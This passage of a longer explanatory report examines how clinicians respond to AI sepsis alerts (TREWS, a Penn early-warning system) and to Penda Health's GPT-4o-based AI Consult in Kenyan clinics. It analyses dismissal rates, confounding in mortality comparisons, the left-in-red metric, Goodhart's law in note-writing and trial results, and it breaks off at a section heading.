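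The effect of having few typical signs of sepsis is more relevant to interpretation. Patients counted as having few if at most one of lactate, white blood cell count and temperature was abnormal. Providers evaluated these patients' alerts about as promptly as others but were more likely to dismiss them, so the problem was apparently not a failure to read the alerts.

The 2022 interview study offers one possible explanation. Henry and colleagues spoke to 13 physicians and seven nurses at one of the five hospitals. TREWS combines many measurements and the patient's history into one risk estimate, while the older alert it replaced fired when a patient met a fixed set of criteria. Most of those interviewed could not say how the logic of the two differed, and some thought that TREWS also just checked whether measurements had crossed set thresholds. A provider who believed this could see a normal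 temperature and white cell count and conclude that the alert had misfired.

This would be a consequential misreading, but the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers did not link individual providers' interviews to the alerts they dismissed, and even a provider who understood the model perfectly would have some reason to doubt sepsis in a patient without the usual signs. The interviewees did not think understanding the model's logic in an individual case would change their decisions. They said they would rely on their own judgement if they disagreed with an alert.

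High alert volume was linked to slightly fewer timely evaluations, which is consistent with alert fatigue, but it had no clear link to wrongful dismissal. During evening and night shifts, providers evaluated alerts about as promptly as at other times but wrongly dismissed them more often. Henry and colleagues suggest that busy providers may have found it quicker to dismiss an alert than to evaluate the patient and complete the documentation. If so, a hospital that tracked only response times would miss the problem.

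### Two comparisons of time to antibiotics

Prompt antibiotics matter in sepsis, so the researchers also asked whether providers who used the page ordered antibiotics sooner. They made two comparisons among the 3,775 patients, both using the median time from the alert to the first antibiotic order and adjusting for the patient's condition, the provider and the workload.

| Patients whose alert was | Compared with patients whose alert was | Antibiotics ordered sooner by |
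|---|---|---|
| Evaluated within three hours, whatever the verdict | Not evaluated within three hours | 1.12 hours |
| Confirmed within three hours | Dismissed or not evaluated within three hours | 1.85 hours |

The larger figure, 1.85 hours, is less useful for judging the alert's effect because it partly measures the difference between patients whom providers thought septic and patients whom they did not. The top row counts dismissed alerts as timely evaluations, but the bottom row puts them in the comparison group. A provider who dismissed an alert had just stated that the patient did not have sepsis, so antibiotics would naturally come later, perhaps only after new symptoms.

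The 1.12-hour figure avoids this problem but may still overstate the effect of the alert. Providers can order treatment from the TREWS page, so they may open it after they have already decided to give antibiotics. For example, a physician might examine a feverish patient, decide to treat, open the page, confirm the alert and order antibiotics two minutes later. The log would record a prompt response to an alert that had no influence on the decision. The researchers excluded patients who already had an antibiotic order, but they could not exclude cases in which the physician had decided to treat and had not yet placed the order.

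Another exclusion may have reduced the difference. Both comparisons and the analysis of wrongful dismissals exclude patients who received their first antibiotics more than 24 hours after the alert. If a provider dismissed a correct alert and nobody treated the patient for two days, that patient would not be counted. The restriction makes it more likely that the antibiotics were related to the alert, but a hospital checking its own dismissals should look at these patients first.

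### Why lower mortality does not prove that confirming saves lives

A companion study by Adams and colleagues (2022) examined deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis at the same five hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026), a review that covers AI in sepsis care, reports that adjusted mortality in that study was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), or 18.7% lower in relative terms, when a provider confirmed the alert within three hours. Together, those two figures imply a fall from roughly 17.6% to 14.3%.

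That difference may reflect which alerts providers chose to confirm, though it would be a large benefit if confirmation caused it. Providers were not randomly assigned to confirm alerts. They confirmed the ones they believed, and the patients they believed to be septic may have had better chances from the start. A hypothetical example shows how large a difference this could produce. Suppose that 2,000 patients have sepsis and that confirming an alert has no effect on survival. Half are clear cases, with a known infection and typical signs, and 10% of them die. The other half are obscure cases, in which another serious illness hides the sepsis, and 20% of them die.

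| | Clear cases | Obscure cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert confirmed | 800 | 400 | 80 + 80 = 160 | 160 ÷ 1,200 = 13.3% |
| Alert not confirmed | 200 | 600 | 20 + 120 = 140 | 140 ÷ 800 = 17.5% |

Mortality is 4.2 points lower after confirmation, even though confirmation had no effect. Clear cases were easier to confirm, and also easier to treat because staff knew what was wrong and which drugs to give. This is confounding, in which something that affects both the response to an alert and the outcome makes the response appear to cause the outcome.

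The dismissal figures suggest that the example is realistic, since providers were 46% more likely to dismiss the alert if a patient with sepsis was severely ill in general. Adjusting for measured severity removes some of this difference, but a severity score leaves out much of what a physician sees at the bedside. One emergency physician in the interview study said of TREWS, "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see," and statistical adjustment has the same limit. Confounding can also make confirmation look less beneficial than it was, because providers were less likely to dismiss alerts for patients over 70, who are generally more likely to die.

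Some of the reduction is plausibly real, because earlier antibiotics help patients with sepsis and confirmed patients received them sooner. Azamfirei and colleagues similarly call the association clinically relevant but note that the design cannot show that the alert caused the reduction.

A randomised trial could settle more of this. A hospital cannot randomly assign physicians to believe an alert, but it could randomise which patients' alerts appear, which would test the whole system. Alternatively, it could send a reminder after an hour for a randomly chosen half of the unanswered alerts. If patients in the reminder group got antibiotics sooner and died less often, the extra evaluations would be the likely reason. Detecting a difference in deaths would require a very large number of patients, so a single hospital might have to measure time to treatment instead.

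Johns Hopkins and two of the adoption study's researchers, Katharine Henry and Suchi Saria, also had a financial interest in good results. All three are entitled to revenue under a licence agreement with the company Bayesian Health, which Saria founded and in which she and the university own shares. They disclosed this, and it does not make the counts wrong. But the researchers chose the time windows, the exclusions and the definition of adoption, and different reasonable choices would have given different figures. A hospital considering buying such a system should want similar results from people with no stake in it.

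### How the response can change whether an alert counts as correct

As with COMPOSER, how providers respond to an alert can affect whether it later counts as correct. This distorts both error rates and can make providers look worse or better than they were.

Suppose an alert fires for 100 patients whose infections will all turn into sepsis without treatment. Providers confirm 70 of the alerts and treat those patients immediately, which prevents organ damage in 20 of them. They dismiss the other 30 alerts, and all 30 patients develop sepsis. A reviewer who counts sepsis cases afterwards finds only 80 correct alerts, of which providers dismissed 30, so M, the share of correct alerts dismissed, appears to be 37.5% instead of 30%. The 20 patients whom treatment protected count as false alerts that providers followed, so more effective treatment makes over-reliance seem greater.

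Suppose an alert fires for 100 dehydrated patients with impaired kidney function but no infection. Providers wrongly confirm 50 of the alerts and order blood cultures and antibiotics for those patients. They dismiss the other 50 and order neither. The criteria in the TREWS study required signs of organ dysfunction together with symptoms and orders that suggested an infection. Under such criteria, the treated patients could count as sepsis cases because of the orders, and the untreated ones would not. M and F would then both be zero, and the providers' judgement would appear perfect in the log even though they had given 50 patients unnecessary antibiotics.

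Identifying sepsis from diagnosis codes is no more reliable. A physician who confirms an alert may write "sepsis" in the notes, which staff then use to assign the codes. The alert can therefore influence the diagnosis code that is later used to judge whether the alert was correct.

It is unclear which effect was stronger at Johns Hopkins. At the hospital in the interview study, TREWS alerted only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, because clinicians had asked for something they could verify. Treatment could not prevent damage that had already begun, so misleading orders were probably the bigger concern there, though the TREWS criteria adjusted for other diseases that can resemble sepsis, which should have excluded some false cases. The 5,256 confirmed alerts without sepsis could still include both patients whom early treatment had protected and patients who had never needed it.

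Timing also makes dismissals hard to judge. Providers had to say whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, but the researchers' criteria could be met later in the stay. A provider who dismissed an alert at noon may have been right then, even if the patient developed sepsis that night. Whether the dismissal was a mistake depends on whether the provider also arranged to check on the patient again, which neither button records.

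To be cautious in their study of wrongful dismissals, Henry and colleagues required at least four days of antibiotics. This makes it less likely that a patient without sepsis counts as a missed case. The stricter definition still depends on treatment, so it also excludes patients who should have had a long course of antibiotics but did not get one because a provider dismissed the alert.

Besides using a period in shadow mode for comparison, hospitals can reduce this problem in several ways. Reviewers can judge whether a patient had sepsis using a record that omits the alert and the provider's verdict, though they will often be able to infer the verdict from the orders. Analysts can calculate M and F under two or more definitions of sepsis and check whether the ranking of wards changes. A hospital that uses only one definition should at least avoid basing it on the orders that the alert is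 meant to prompt.

### Asking clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania

The TREWS log records what providers concluded, but not whether the alert influenced them. A physician who confirms sepsis may have suspected it for hours before the alert. To address this, the Pennsylvania researchers asked clinicians directly. In *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019) studied an alert designed to predict severe sepsis and septic shock at a teaching hospital in Philadelphia. Over six weeks in late 2016, five months after its launch, the alert fired 362 times for patients outside intensive care.

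The researchers sent questionnaires to nurses and providers within six hours of each alert and again 48 hours after it. In the first round, 180 nurses and 107 providers answered, for response rates of 50% and 30%.

| Answer within six hours of the alert | Nurses | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Found something new about the patient after responding | 24% | 13% |
| Thought the patient had sepsis when the alert appeared | 13% | 40% |
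| Did not change their view of the patient's risk | 55% | 62% |
| Said the alert changed how they managed the patient | 30% | 9% |
| Found the alert helpful | 42% | 16% |

Ginestra and colleagues conclude that clinicians had a poor opinion of the alert, which is a fair summary of the answers. But a low rate of changed management does not by itself mean that clinicians responded badly. *Machine Learning to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2019), a summary of the companion study of the model, gives a positive predictive value of 29%. If clinicians had changed their plans for every correct alert and no false one, about 29% would have reported a change. The appropriate rate would be lower if staff had already begun treating some of the patients. However, the companion study counted a patient as having severe sepsis only if a blood or urine culture was positive. Some patients with sepsis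 have negative cultures, so more than 29% of the alerts may have warranted a response.

The measured outcomes fit the survey fairly well, since most clinicians did not report changing their plans. Giannini (2019) describes a modest effect on clinical measures. Patients who moved to intensive care got there sooner, but there was no significant difference in deaths.

The survey also collected information that a log of clicks and time stamps could not. More than half of the clinicians in both groups said that their view of the patient's risk had not changed. *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, an earlier conference abstract on the same survey, reports that clinicians who disliked the alert said it fired for irrelevant findings or for abnormalities they already knew about. Those who liked it mentioned better communication within the team and closer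 monitoring, which an analyst who looked only for new antibiotics or tests could miss.

The share of providers who thought the patient already had sepsis was three times the share of nurses who did. A hospital that asked only providers for their assessment, as Johns Hopkins did, would not learn when nurses disagreed. But the two groups did not always answer about the same alerts, so some of the gap may come from differences between patients. Pairing the nurse's and provider's answers for each alert would show how often they disagreed about the same patient.

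Low response rates make all of these percentages uncertain. The 9% of providers who reported a change in management were about ten people, and no provider answered for 70% of the alerts. Providers who found the alert useless may have ignored the questionnaire too, or those who acted on it may have been too busy with the patient to reply. Only 43 nurses and 44 providers answered the second questionnaire. The conference abstract reported that the share of providers who found the alert helpful rose from 13% at six hours to 33% at 48 hours. But 83 providers had answered the first questionnaire and 30 the second, so the change may only reflect who kept replying.

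The abstract and the final paper conflict on how many nurses thought the patient had sepsis. The abstract, which covered 247 of the alerts, reported 38% of 132 nurses, or about 50. The final paper reported 13% of 180 nurses, or about 23. Additional responses can't reduce the number who said yes, so either the researchers changed how they counted the answers or one of the figures is wrong.

These answers also don't show whether clinicians understood that the alert was a prediction. A nurse who said that the patient did not have sepsis might have been watching for the first signs, or might have taken the alert for a mistaken diagnosis. A hospital could find out by adding a question such as "What is this alert warning you about, and over what period?" Asking clinicians to estimate the patient's risk would also show whether they treat a warning with a positive predictive value of 29% as near-certain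 or as negligible.

### Following an alert without agreeing with it

A nurse can understand an alert, believe it is wrong and still follow it. *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You*, a 2023 article in *The Wall Street Journal*, reports such a case at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. A nurse thought a sepsis alert for a patient on a cancer ward was false because the patient had leukaemia, which can affect blood counts in ways that resemble an infection. By her account, the hospital's rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor agreed to override it, and she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, and the alert turned out to be false. The nurse was also a union representative, and a single account can't show how common such cases are.

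The nurse described what she thought would happen if she used her own judgement. A hospital's policy may well be that an alert is only a starting point and that clinicians make the final decisions. But if staff still believe that overriding an alert is risky for them, a low override rate is weak evidence that they agree with the alerts.

The log of this case would contain an alert followed by a blood test. An analyst would count this as a false alert that the nurse followed, which would raise F and look like over-reliance even though she had spotted the error. Training her to recognise false alerts would not help, because she already could. The hospital would need to change the rule or make it easier to reach a doctor.

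Dismissals can also be misleading, because a provider might agree with a TREWS alert but dismiss it to avoid the treatment attached to it. Confirming an alert is tied to starting a standard set of sepsis treatments, including large volumes of fluid, which can be dangerous for patients with heart failure or kidney disease. Henry and colleagues suspected that some providers might dismiss correct alerts to avoid giving the fluids. They found no clear sign of this, since patients with those conditions had a dismissal ratio of 1.08, with a confidence interval that included 1 (no difference).

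Hospitals could identify these cases by asking clinicians separately what they believe and what they are doing. The UC Davis nurse could then have recorded "I don't think this patient has sepsis" and "I am following the protocol". A hospital that collected a few hundred such answers would learn how often its staff follow alerts they don't believe, provided staff trust the hospital not to use the answers against them.

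## Language-model alerts in Kenyan clinics

A language model that comments on a whole consultation may warn about a missing temperature, an unnecessary antibiotic or an overlooked diagnosis, so no single outcome shows whether the clinician responded well. A sepsis alert concerns one illness, and the hospital can at least check later whether the patient had it. Some of the most detailed evidence on how clinicians respond to language-model warnings comes from Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and complete a one-year internship. They diagnose and prescribe on their own, often with no senior colleague to consult.

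Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinical officer's notes, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows the model's comments in the record system.

### The first version, which clinicians had to ask for

In the first version, which Penda launched in February 2024, clinicians pressed a button when they wanted advice. They used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, during which the share rose from 4% to 47% (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026, *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*). Clinicians might skip it when a case looked familiar, so it was unlikely to catch mistakes they made when they felt confident.

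Clinicians rated 31% of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive, but they often did not change their notes after receiving advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked for the most detailed form of advice. The physicians judged that 99% of the advice fitted local guidelines, yet clinicians did not change their notes in response in 62% of the visits. Leaving the notes unchanged was probably right in some of these visits, since the physicians found no safety concern in 63% of the original notes.

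The reviewers considered 115 of the responses potentially harmful. In 67 of those visits (58%), the final notes fully or partly reflected the harmful advice. By contrast, the tool helped reduce or remove a risk in only about a fifth of the visits where the original notes contained one. Clinicians therefore appeared to adopt harmful advice more readily than useful advice, but about a third of the harmful responses were harmful because they omitted an important diagnosis, and a clinician could "adopt" an omission by leaving the note unchanged.

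### How the automatic version works

Penda released a second version in January 2025, which runs without the clinician requesting it. Each time the clinician finishes typing in the chief complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications field and moves on, the software sends the notes to the model (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

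| Output | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical concerns | A pop-up, which the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing |

Yellow outputs are therefore non-interruptive alerts, and red ones are interruptive. After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can still proceed without changing anything.

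Penda set the thresholds by giving the model instructions and examples. For instance, missing vital signs trigger a red alert because clinicians need those readings to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Early tests produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda made that threshold more lenient.

The timing of alerts was another difficulty. Penda first tried running the model only when the patient went on to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient and felt uncomfortable changing them. When clinicians wrote up their notes late, the patient might already have collected the medicine by the time the alert appeared, so Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit.

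### The left-in-red rate

The model produced more than 8,000 outputs a day, too many for managers to read. They summarised them in one measure, the "left in red" rate:

Left-in-red rate = visits whose final output in any category is red ÷ all visits

Suppose a clinician prescribes an antibiotic for a child with a cold, and a red alert questions it. If the clinician removes the antibiotic, the model reads the new plan and will probably return green or yellow. If the clinician acknowledges the alert but keeps the antibiotic, the visit stays red. The measure is more informative than a count of acknowledgements because it depends on what the clinician did after seeing the alert.

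Korom and colleagues suggest that the rate may be high because clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them, or deliberately chose not to follow them. A clinic can't tell from the rate alone which reason applies, and each needs a different remedy, so it would still need log data, chart reviews or interviews.

Some visits stay red for other reasons. The patient may have left, or the clinic may not have the recommended test. The clinician may also have dealt with the concern but still received a red rating. One clinician who prescribed injections complained that "the AI rates me red even after documenting that my patient vomits everything". Others mentioned getting red alerts for incomplete treatment after they had given a single immediate dose.

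The left-in-red rate also excludes yellow alerts, so it would not change if a clinician left an important one unopened. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert advised the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

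### Comparing clinicians with a group in shadow mode

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. For the second group, the tool ran in shadow mode, so the clinicians did not see its output.

Korom and colleagues give the total as 39,849 visits in their abstract, but their two groups, of 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579. Two digits were probably swapped, since OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the first group as 20,859.

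At the start, the left-in-red rate was between 35% and 40% in both groups. Clinicians who saw the alerts ended their visits in red almost as often as those in the shadow-mode group, who did not see them. Without that comparison, Penda might have concluded that clinicians were resolving a fair number of alerts. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, so poor advice did not seem to be the main reason the rates were so similar.

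Part of the problem was that the system had become slow as more people used it at once, so comments arrived too late to be useful. Staff discovered this by watching clinicians at work, and Penda rewrote the software to return comments in under three seconds on average. In March, it also began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Respected staff at each clinic explained the tool and coached others, and teams discussed real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert. Penda also told each clinician their left-in-red rate and their decile among their peers.

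The AI group's rate then fell to 20%, while the control group's stayed at about 40%. The share of visits whose first output in any category was red also fell in the AI group.

| | AI group, start | AI group, end | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output red in any category | 45% | 35% | 45–50% throughout |
| Final output red in any category | 35–40% | 20% | 35–40% at first, then about 40% |

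These figures give a rough estimate of how much of the improvement came from clinicians responding to alerts. In the control group, between a tenth and a fifth of red visits cleared without anyone seeing an alert, presumably because clinicians later completed their notes. By the end, about 43% of red visits in the AI group cleared (15 ÷ 35). If they had cleared only at the control group's rate, about 30% of the AI group's visits would have ended in red instead of 20%.

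On this estimate, about half of the 20-point gap between the groups came from resolving more red alerts and half from triggering fewer. It is approximate because an output can also turn red later in a visit. To measure responses, a clinic should divide by the visits that had a red alert at any point, because a rate based on all visits also falls when fewer alerts appear.

The study can't show which of Penda's measures worked, because the faster software, coaching and peer comparison overlapped. The gap in treatment errors between the AI and control groups widened after the first month. In that month, physicians who rated the visits found 4.3% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. In the main period, they found 12.7% fewer treatment errors and 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors.

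The average also hid a group of clinicians who did not keep improving. Among clinicians who left the fewest visits in red (the 10th percentile), the rate fell from 20% to 0%. Among those who left the most (the 90th percentile), it rose again towards the end of the study. Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians may have been generally disengaged. That is plausible, but they may also have disagreed with the model, seen more difficult patients or worked in clinics where its advice was harder to follow.

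Chance could also explain some of the rise, because a typical clinician in the AI group had only about 35 eligible visits a week, and only five or six of the 57 clinicians were above the 90th percentile. A manager who tracks individual clinicians should look at several weeks of visits and some of the charts before deciding that one of them ignores alerts.

OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse and report it, and employed seven of the 18 authors. It also selected the physicians who rated the visits and, by its own account, advised on the tool's further development. Robert Korom, the first author, is Penda's chief medical officer. Both organisations therefore stood to gain from a good result. Assignment was random and the raters did not know which group they were rating, which limits how much these interests could have affected the findings, but an independent team should still repeat the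 analysis.

### Safety reports on unseen and unheeded alerts

Penda's staff can report any concern about a patient's safety. During the rollout they filed 12 reports, seven about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the control group.

| What the review found | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave a warning that might have prevented or reduced harm | 3, not seen or not followed | 3, hidden from the clinician |
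| The model failed to give a useful warning | 3 | 0 |
| The notes lacked the necessary information, or the patient left early | 1 | 2 |

One of the three AI-group patients whose clinicians did not see or follow a warning was an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, who died. The model had produced several red outputs that recommended rechecking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. The reviewers could not tell whether the clinician had seen these outputs, because the infant died early in the rollout, when the pop-ups were unreliable and Penda did not yet track acknowledgements. A log of when the pop-up appeared could at least have shown whether the software delivered the warning.

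A young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died in the control group. The model had again produced several red outputs, but the clinician could not see them because the tool was in shadow mode. Any clinic that uses shadow mode should decide beforehand whether someone will read the hidden alerts and when that person may step in. Stepping in makes the comparison less reliable, but ignoring an urgent warning could lead to a patient's death.

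Korom and colleagues found no report in which the model's advice had actively caused harm. This is weak reassurance, because staff file reports when they notice a problem, and a clinician who followed plausible but wrong advice might not notice one.

### Does a red output indicate an error?

Korom and colleagues tested whether the colours matched the quality of care by comparing them with ratings from 108 physicians, who reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how often the physicians found an error, by the colour of the final output in that category.

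| Category | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 14.5% | 22.7% | 33.3% |
| Investigations | 30.7% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Diagnosis | 20.5% | 35.3% | 46.2% |
| Treatment | 33.6% | 54.0% | 68.1% |

Errors in history, diagnosis and treatment became more common as the colour went from green to red. The left-in-red rate is therefore reasonable for comparing large groups, but the colour is a poor guide to any single visit. The physicians found no treatment error in about a third of the visits where treatment was left in red, and found an error in about a third of the visits where it ended in green.

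The colours did not predict errors in the choice of tests. The estimate for visits left in red is imprecise (95% confidence interval 19.9% to 41.1%), so a modest relationship could exist. Until a larger sample shows one, clinics have little reason to use red outputs to monitor how well clinicians order tests.

The physicians also often disagreed with each other about whether there was an error. Two physicians rated 1,387 of the visits, and Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's, ranged from 0.22 for treatment to 0.29 for investigations. Random disagreement usually makes real differences look smaller, so the true relationship between colour and errors could be stronger than it appears in the table.

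The relationship could also look stronger than it is because the physicians and the model both assessed only the written record. If a clinician examines a patient properly but writes little about it, the model may return red and the physician may record an error. Agreement between them would then partly reflect how well clinicians write notes.

### Clearing an alert by changing the note

A clinician can also turn a red output green without changing the patient's care. Suppose the model returns red because the notes on a coughing child contain no breathing rate, and three clinicians respond in different ways:

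- The first counts the child's breaths, finds that they are too fast and treats the child for pneumonia.
- The second had already counted them and now enters the normal result.
- The third enters a normal number without counting.

The left-in-red rate counts all three visits as resolved, although only the first clinician improved the child's care. The second improved the record, and the third made it worse, because the next person to read it will believe the number. A clinician could similarly keep an unnecessary antibiotic and change the diagnosis from a viral to a bacterial infection.

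This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve it for its own sake. Penda gave its clinicians such a reason when it ranked them by their left-in-red rates. Nobody has shown that clinicians falsified notes, and most may have responded honestly. But the published results can't rule out falsification, and a change in notes would explain some of them at least as well as a change in care would.

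Notes in the AI group were longer from the start, with a median of 500 characters against 400 in the control group. By the end, the medians were 600 and 490. The researchers also had two OpenAI models rate the visits. The estimated reduction in treatment errors with the tool was 21.5% from GPT-4.1's ratings, 19.1% from o3's and 12.7% from the physicians'. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that Goodhart's law might explain the gap between the models' and physicians' ratings, since clinicians had spent weeks revising their notes in response to a language model. Other language models may rate the same kind of note more highly.

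The falling share of visits that started red is also ambiguous. Korom and colleagues take it as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the model commented, but clinicians may equally have learned which details to add to their notes to prevent a red alert. Either change would be useful if the added details were true, but if nobody reads a patient's notes again, only better decisions would help that patient.

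Other results suggest that care did change. The physicians found fewer inappropriate medications in the AI group, which would be hard to explain by longer notes alone. Clinicians with the tool also spent more time on each visit (a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0), and the gap widened in visits where the model ran more often. They may have spent some of the extra time examining patients again, but some of it may have gone to typing.

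Penda called patients eight days after their visits, but only about 39% answered. Among those who did, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The difference could be due to chance.

A clinic could investigate by comparing a sample of cleared alerts with evidence that the clinician did not enter. Pharmacy records would show whether the patient received the antibiotic, and laboratory records would show whether a test took place. For examinations, staff could ask during the telephone call, for example, whether anyone listened to the child's chest. Time stamps would also help, because a clinician who entered a full set of vital signs ten seconds after the alert either measured them earlier or did not measure them.

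Running the model twice on the same notes would also help. A language model may give different answers to the same input, and one clinician complained that the tool kept changing its approach. If 5% of red outputs turned yellow on the second run, the clinic could expect about 5% of red alerts to clear even when the clinician had changed nothing.

### The 2026 randomised trial

Some of the researchers who reviewed the first version's safety then tested whether the automatic version helped patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the automatic version. They counted treatment as having failed if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level,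 or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. A ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial found no clear difference. NPR describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

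Both results can be correct because the adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and clinicians. Patients were unevenly spread. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, had 1,088 in the tool group and 401 in the control group. If treatment failed more often at clinics where the tool group had more patients, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. A primary care clinic therefore can't expect to learn from a few months of patient outcomes whether its staff respond well to alerts.

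Clinicians in the control group may also have already learned from AI Consult, which would have made the difference between the groups smaller. The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier rollout ended, and Penda has only a little over 100 clinical officers, so many of those in the control group had probably used the tool shortly before.

The clearest improvement was in the notes. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as better decision-making. That may be right, but the record system also let clinicians copy the model's suggestions into their notes. A reviewer reading a copied treatment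 plan would see good advice, whether or not the clinician had explained it to the patient or carried it out.

The measures that depended less on wording showed little change. The researchers found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use among patients with a fever, treatment of newly diagnosed high blood pressure, or referrals of malnourished children, though some of these groups were small. After adjustment, spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool. This is some evidence that prescribing changed, but the researchers decided to analyse spending only after the trial.

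The Gates Foundation, which also supports NPR's global health reporting, funded the trial. OpenAI had no role in the trial, but it had given Penda computing credits and technical guidance for the tool. Korom and another researcher on the trial hold stock options in Penda.

### Following part of the advice

The panel of family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated 91.8% of the alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The rest were rated neutral. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

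At least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions involved following some or all of the advice. Clinicians rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases, so refusals could account for at most 232 of the unjustified decisions. A diagram in the article gives the counts for each combination, and only one arrangement of them matches the published totals.

| Clinician's response to the advice | Justified | Not justified | Total |
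|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 180 | 15 | 195 |
| Followed partly | 86 | 487 | 573 |
| Did not follow | 18 | 214 | 232 |
| Total | 284 | 716 | 1,000 |

The true number is therefore 502, or 70% of the unjustified decisions. A dashboard that counted any adherence as following the alert would show 76.8% uptake and miss all 502. One that counted only full adherence would flag 805 decisions, including 701 of the 716 that the panel considered unjustified. This stricter rule matches the panel's verdicts much better, but it would also flag 104 decisions that the panel accepted.

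The panel judged 92% of decisions to follow the advice fully to be justified, compared with 15% of decisions to follow it partly and 8% of decisions to reject it. These figures are hard to interpret because the article does not give the panel's criteria for "justified". Since most of the advice was sound, clinicians may usually have been wrong to depart from it. The panel may also have treated full adherence to sound advice as the standard, in which case "unjustified" means little more than "did not follow fully".

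The difference matters because a red alert can contain several suggestions. Suppose an alert about a feverish infant recommends measuring blood oxygen, testing for malaria and referring the child to hospital. A clinician who measures the oxygen, finds it normal and runs the malaria test may have good reason not to refer. Another clinician may also follow only part of the advice, but put the child at risk by running the malaria test and ignoring dangerously low oxygen.

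Partial adherence can also make the left-in-red rate look better than it should. If a clinician acts on only one of three suggestions, the model may still change its output from red to yellow. The visit would then count as resolved even if the clinician had ignored the most important suggestion. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of final colours with a panel's verdicts on partial adherence, though Penda's logs and the trial's reviews should make one possible.

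Clinics could learn more by splitting each sampled alert into separate suggestions. Before looking at the clinician's response, a reviewer would mark which suggestions were sound for that patient and which were essential. The reviewer would then note whether the clinician had already done each one, did it after the alert, declined it for a stated reason, could not do it, or left it undone without explanation. This takes longer than counting colours, but reviewing a few dozen alerts a month would show whether clinicians mostly skip minor suggestions or essential ones.

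## Wrong advice in experiments: measuring over-reliance

A clinician who accepts every alert leaves no overrides or complaints to review, and looks ideal by most of the measures that hospitals collect. Only wrong alerts can reveal over-reliance, because careful checking and blind acceptance lead to the same action when an alert is right.

Two doctors might each receive 100 alerts, 90 of them correct. One checks every alert, follows the 90 correct ones and rejects 8 of the 10 wrong ones. The other accepts all 100 without reading them. The log shows 8 overrides for the careful doctor and none for the careless one, so the careless doctor appears more compliant. The careful doctor followed 20% of the wrong alerts, and the careless doctor followed 100%.

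Over-reliance therefore becomes harder to measure as models improve. If only 1 alert in 100 were wrong, the two doctors would differ on a single case. A hospital also needs to know what clinicians would have done without the alert, since a doctor who follows a wrong alert might have made the same mistake without it. Experiments can deal with both problems, because researchers can plant as many errors as they need and compare clinicians who saw those errors with clinicians who didn't.

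### Physicians who received wrong advice from ChatGPT

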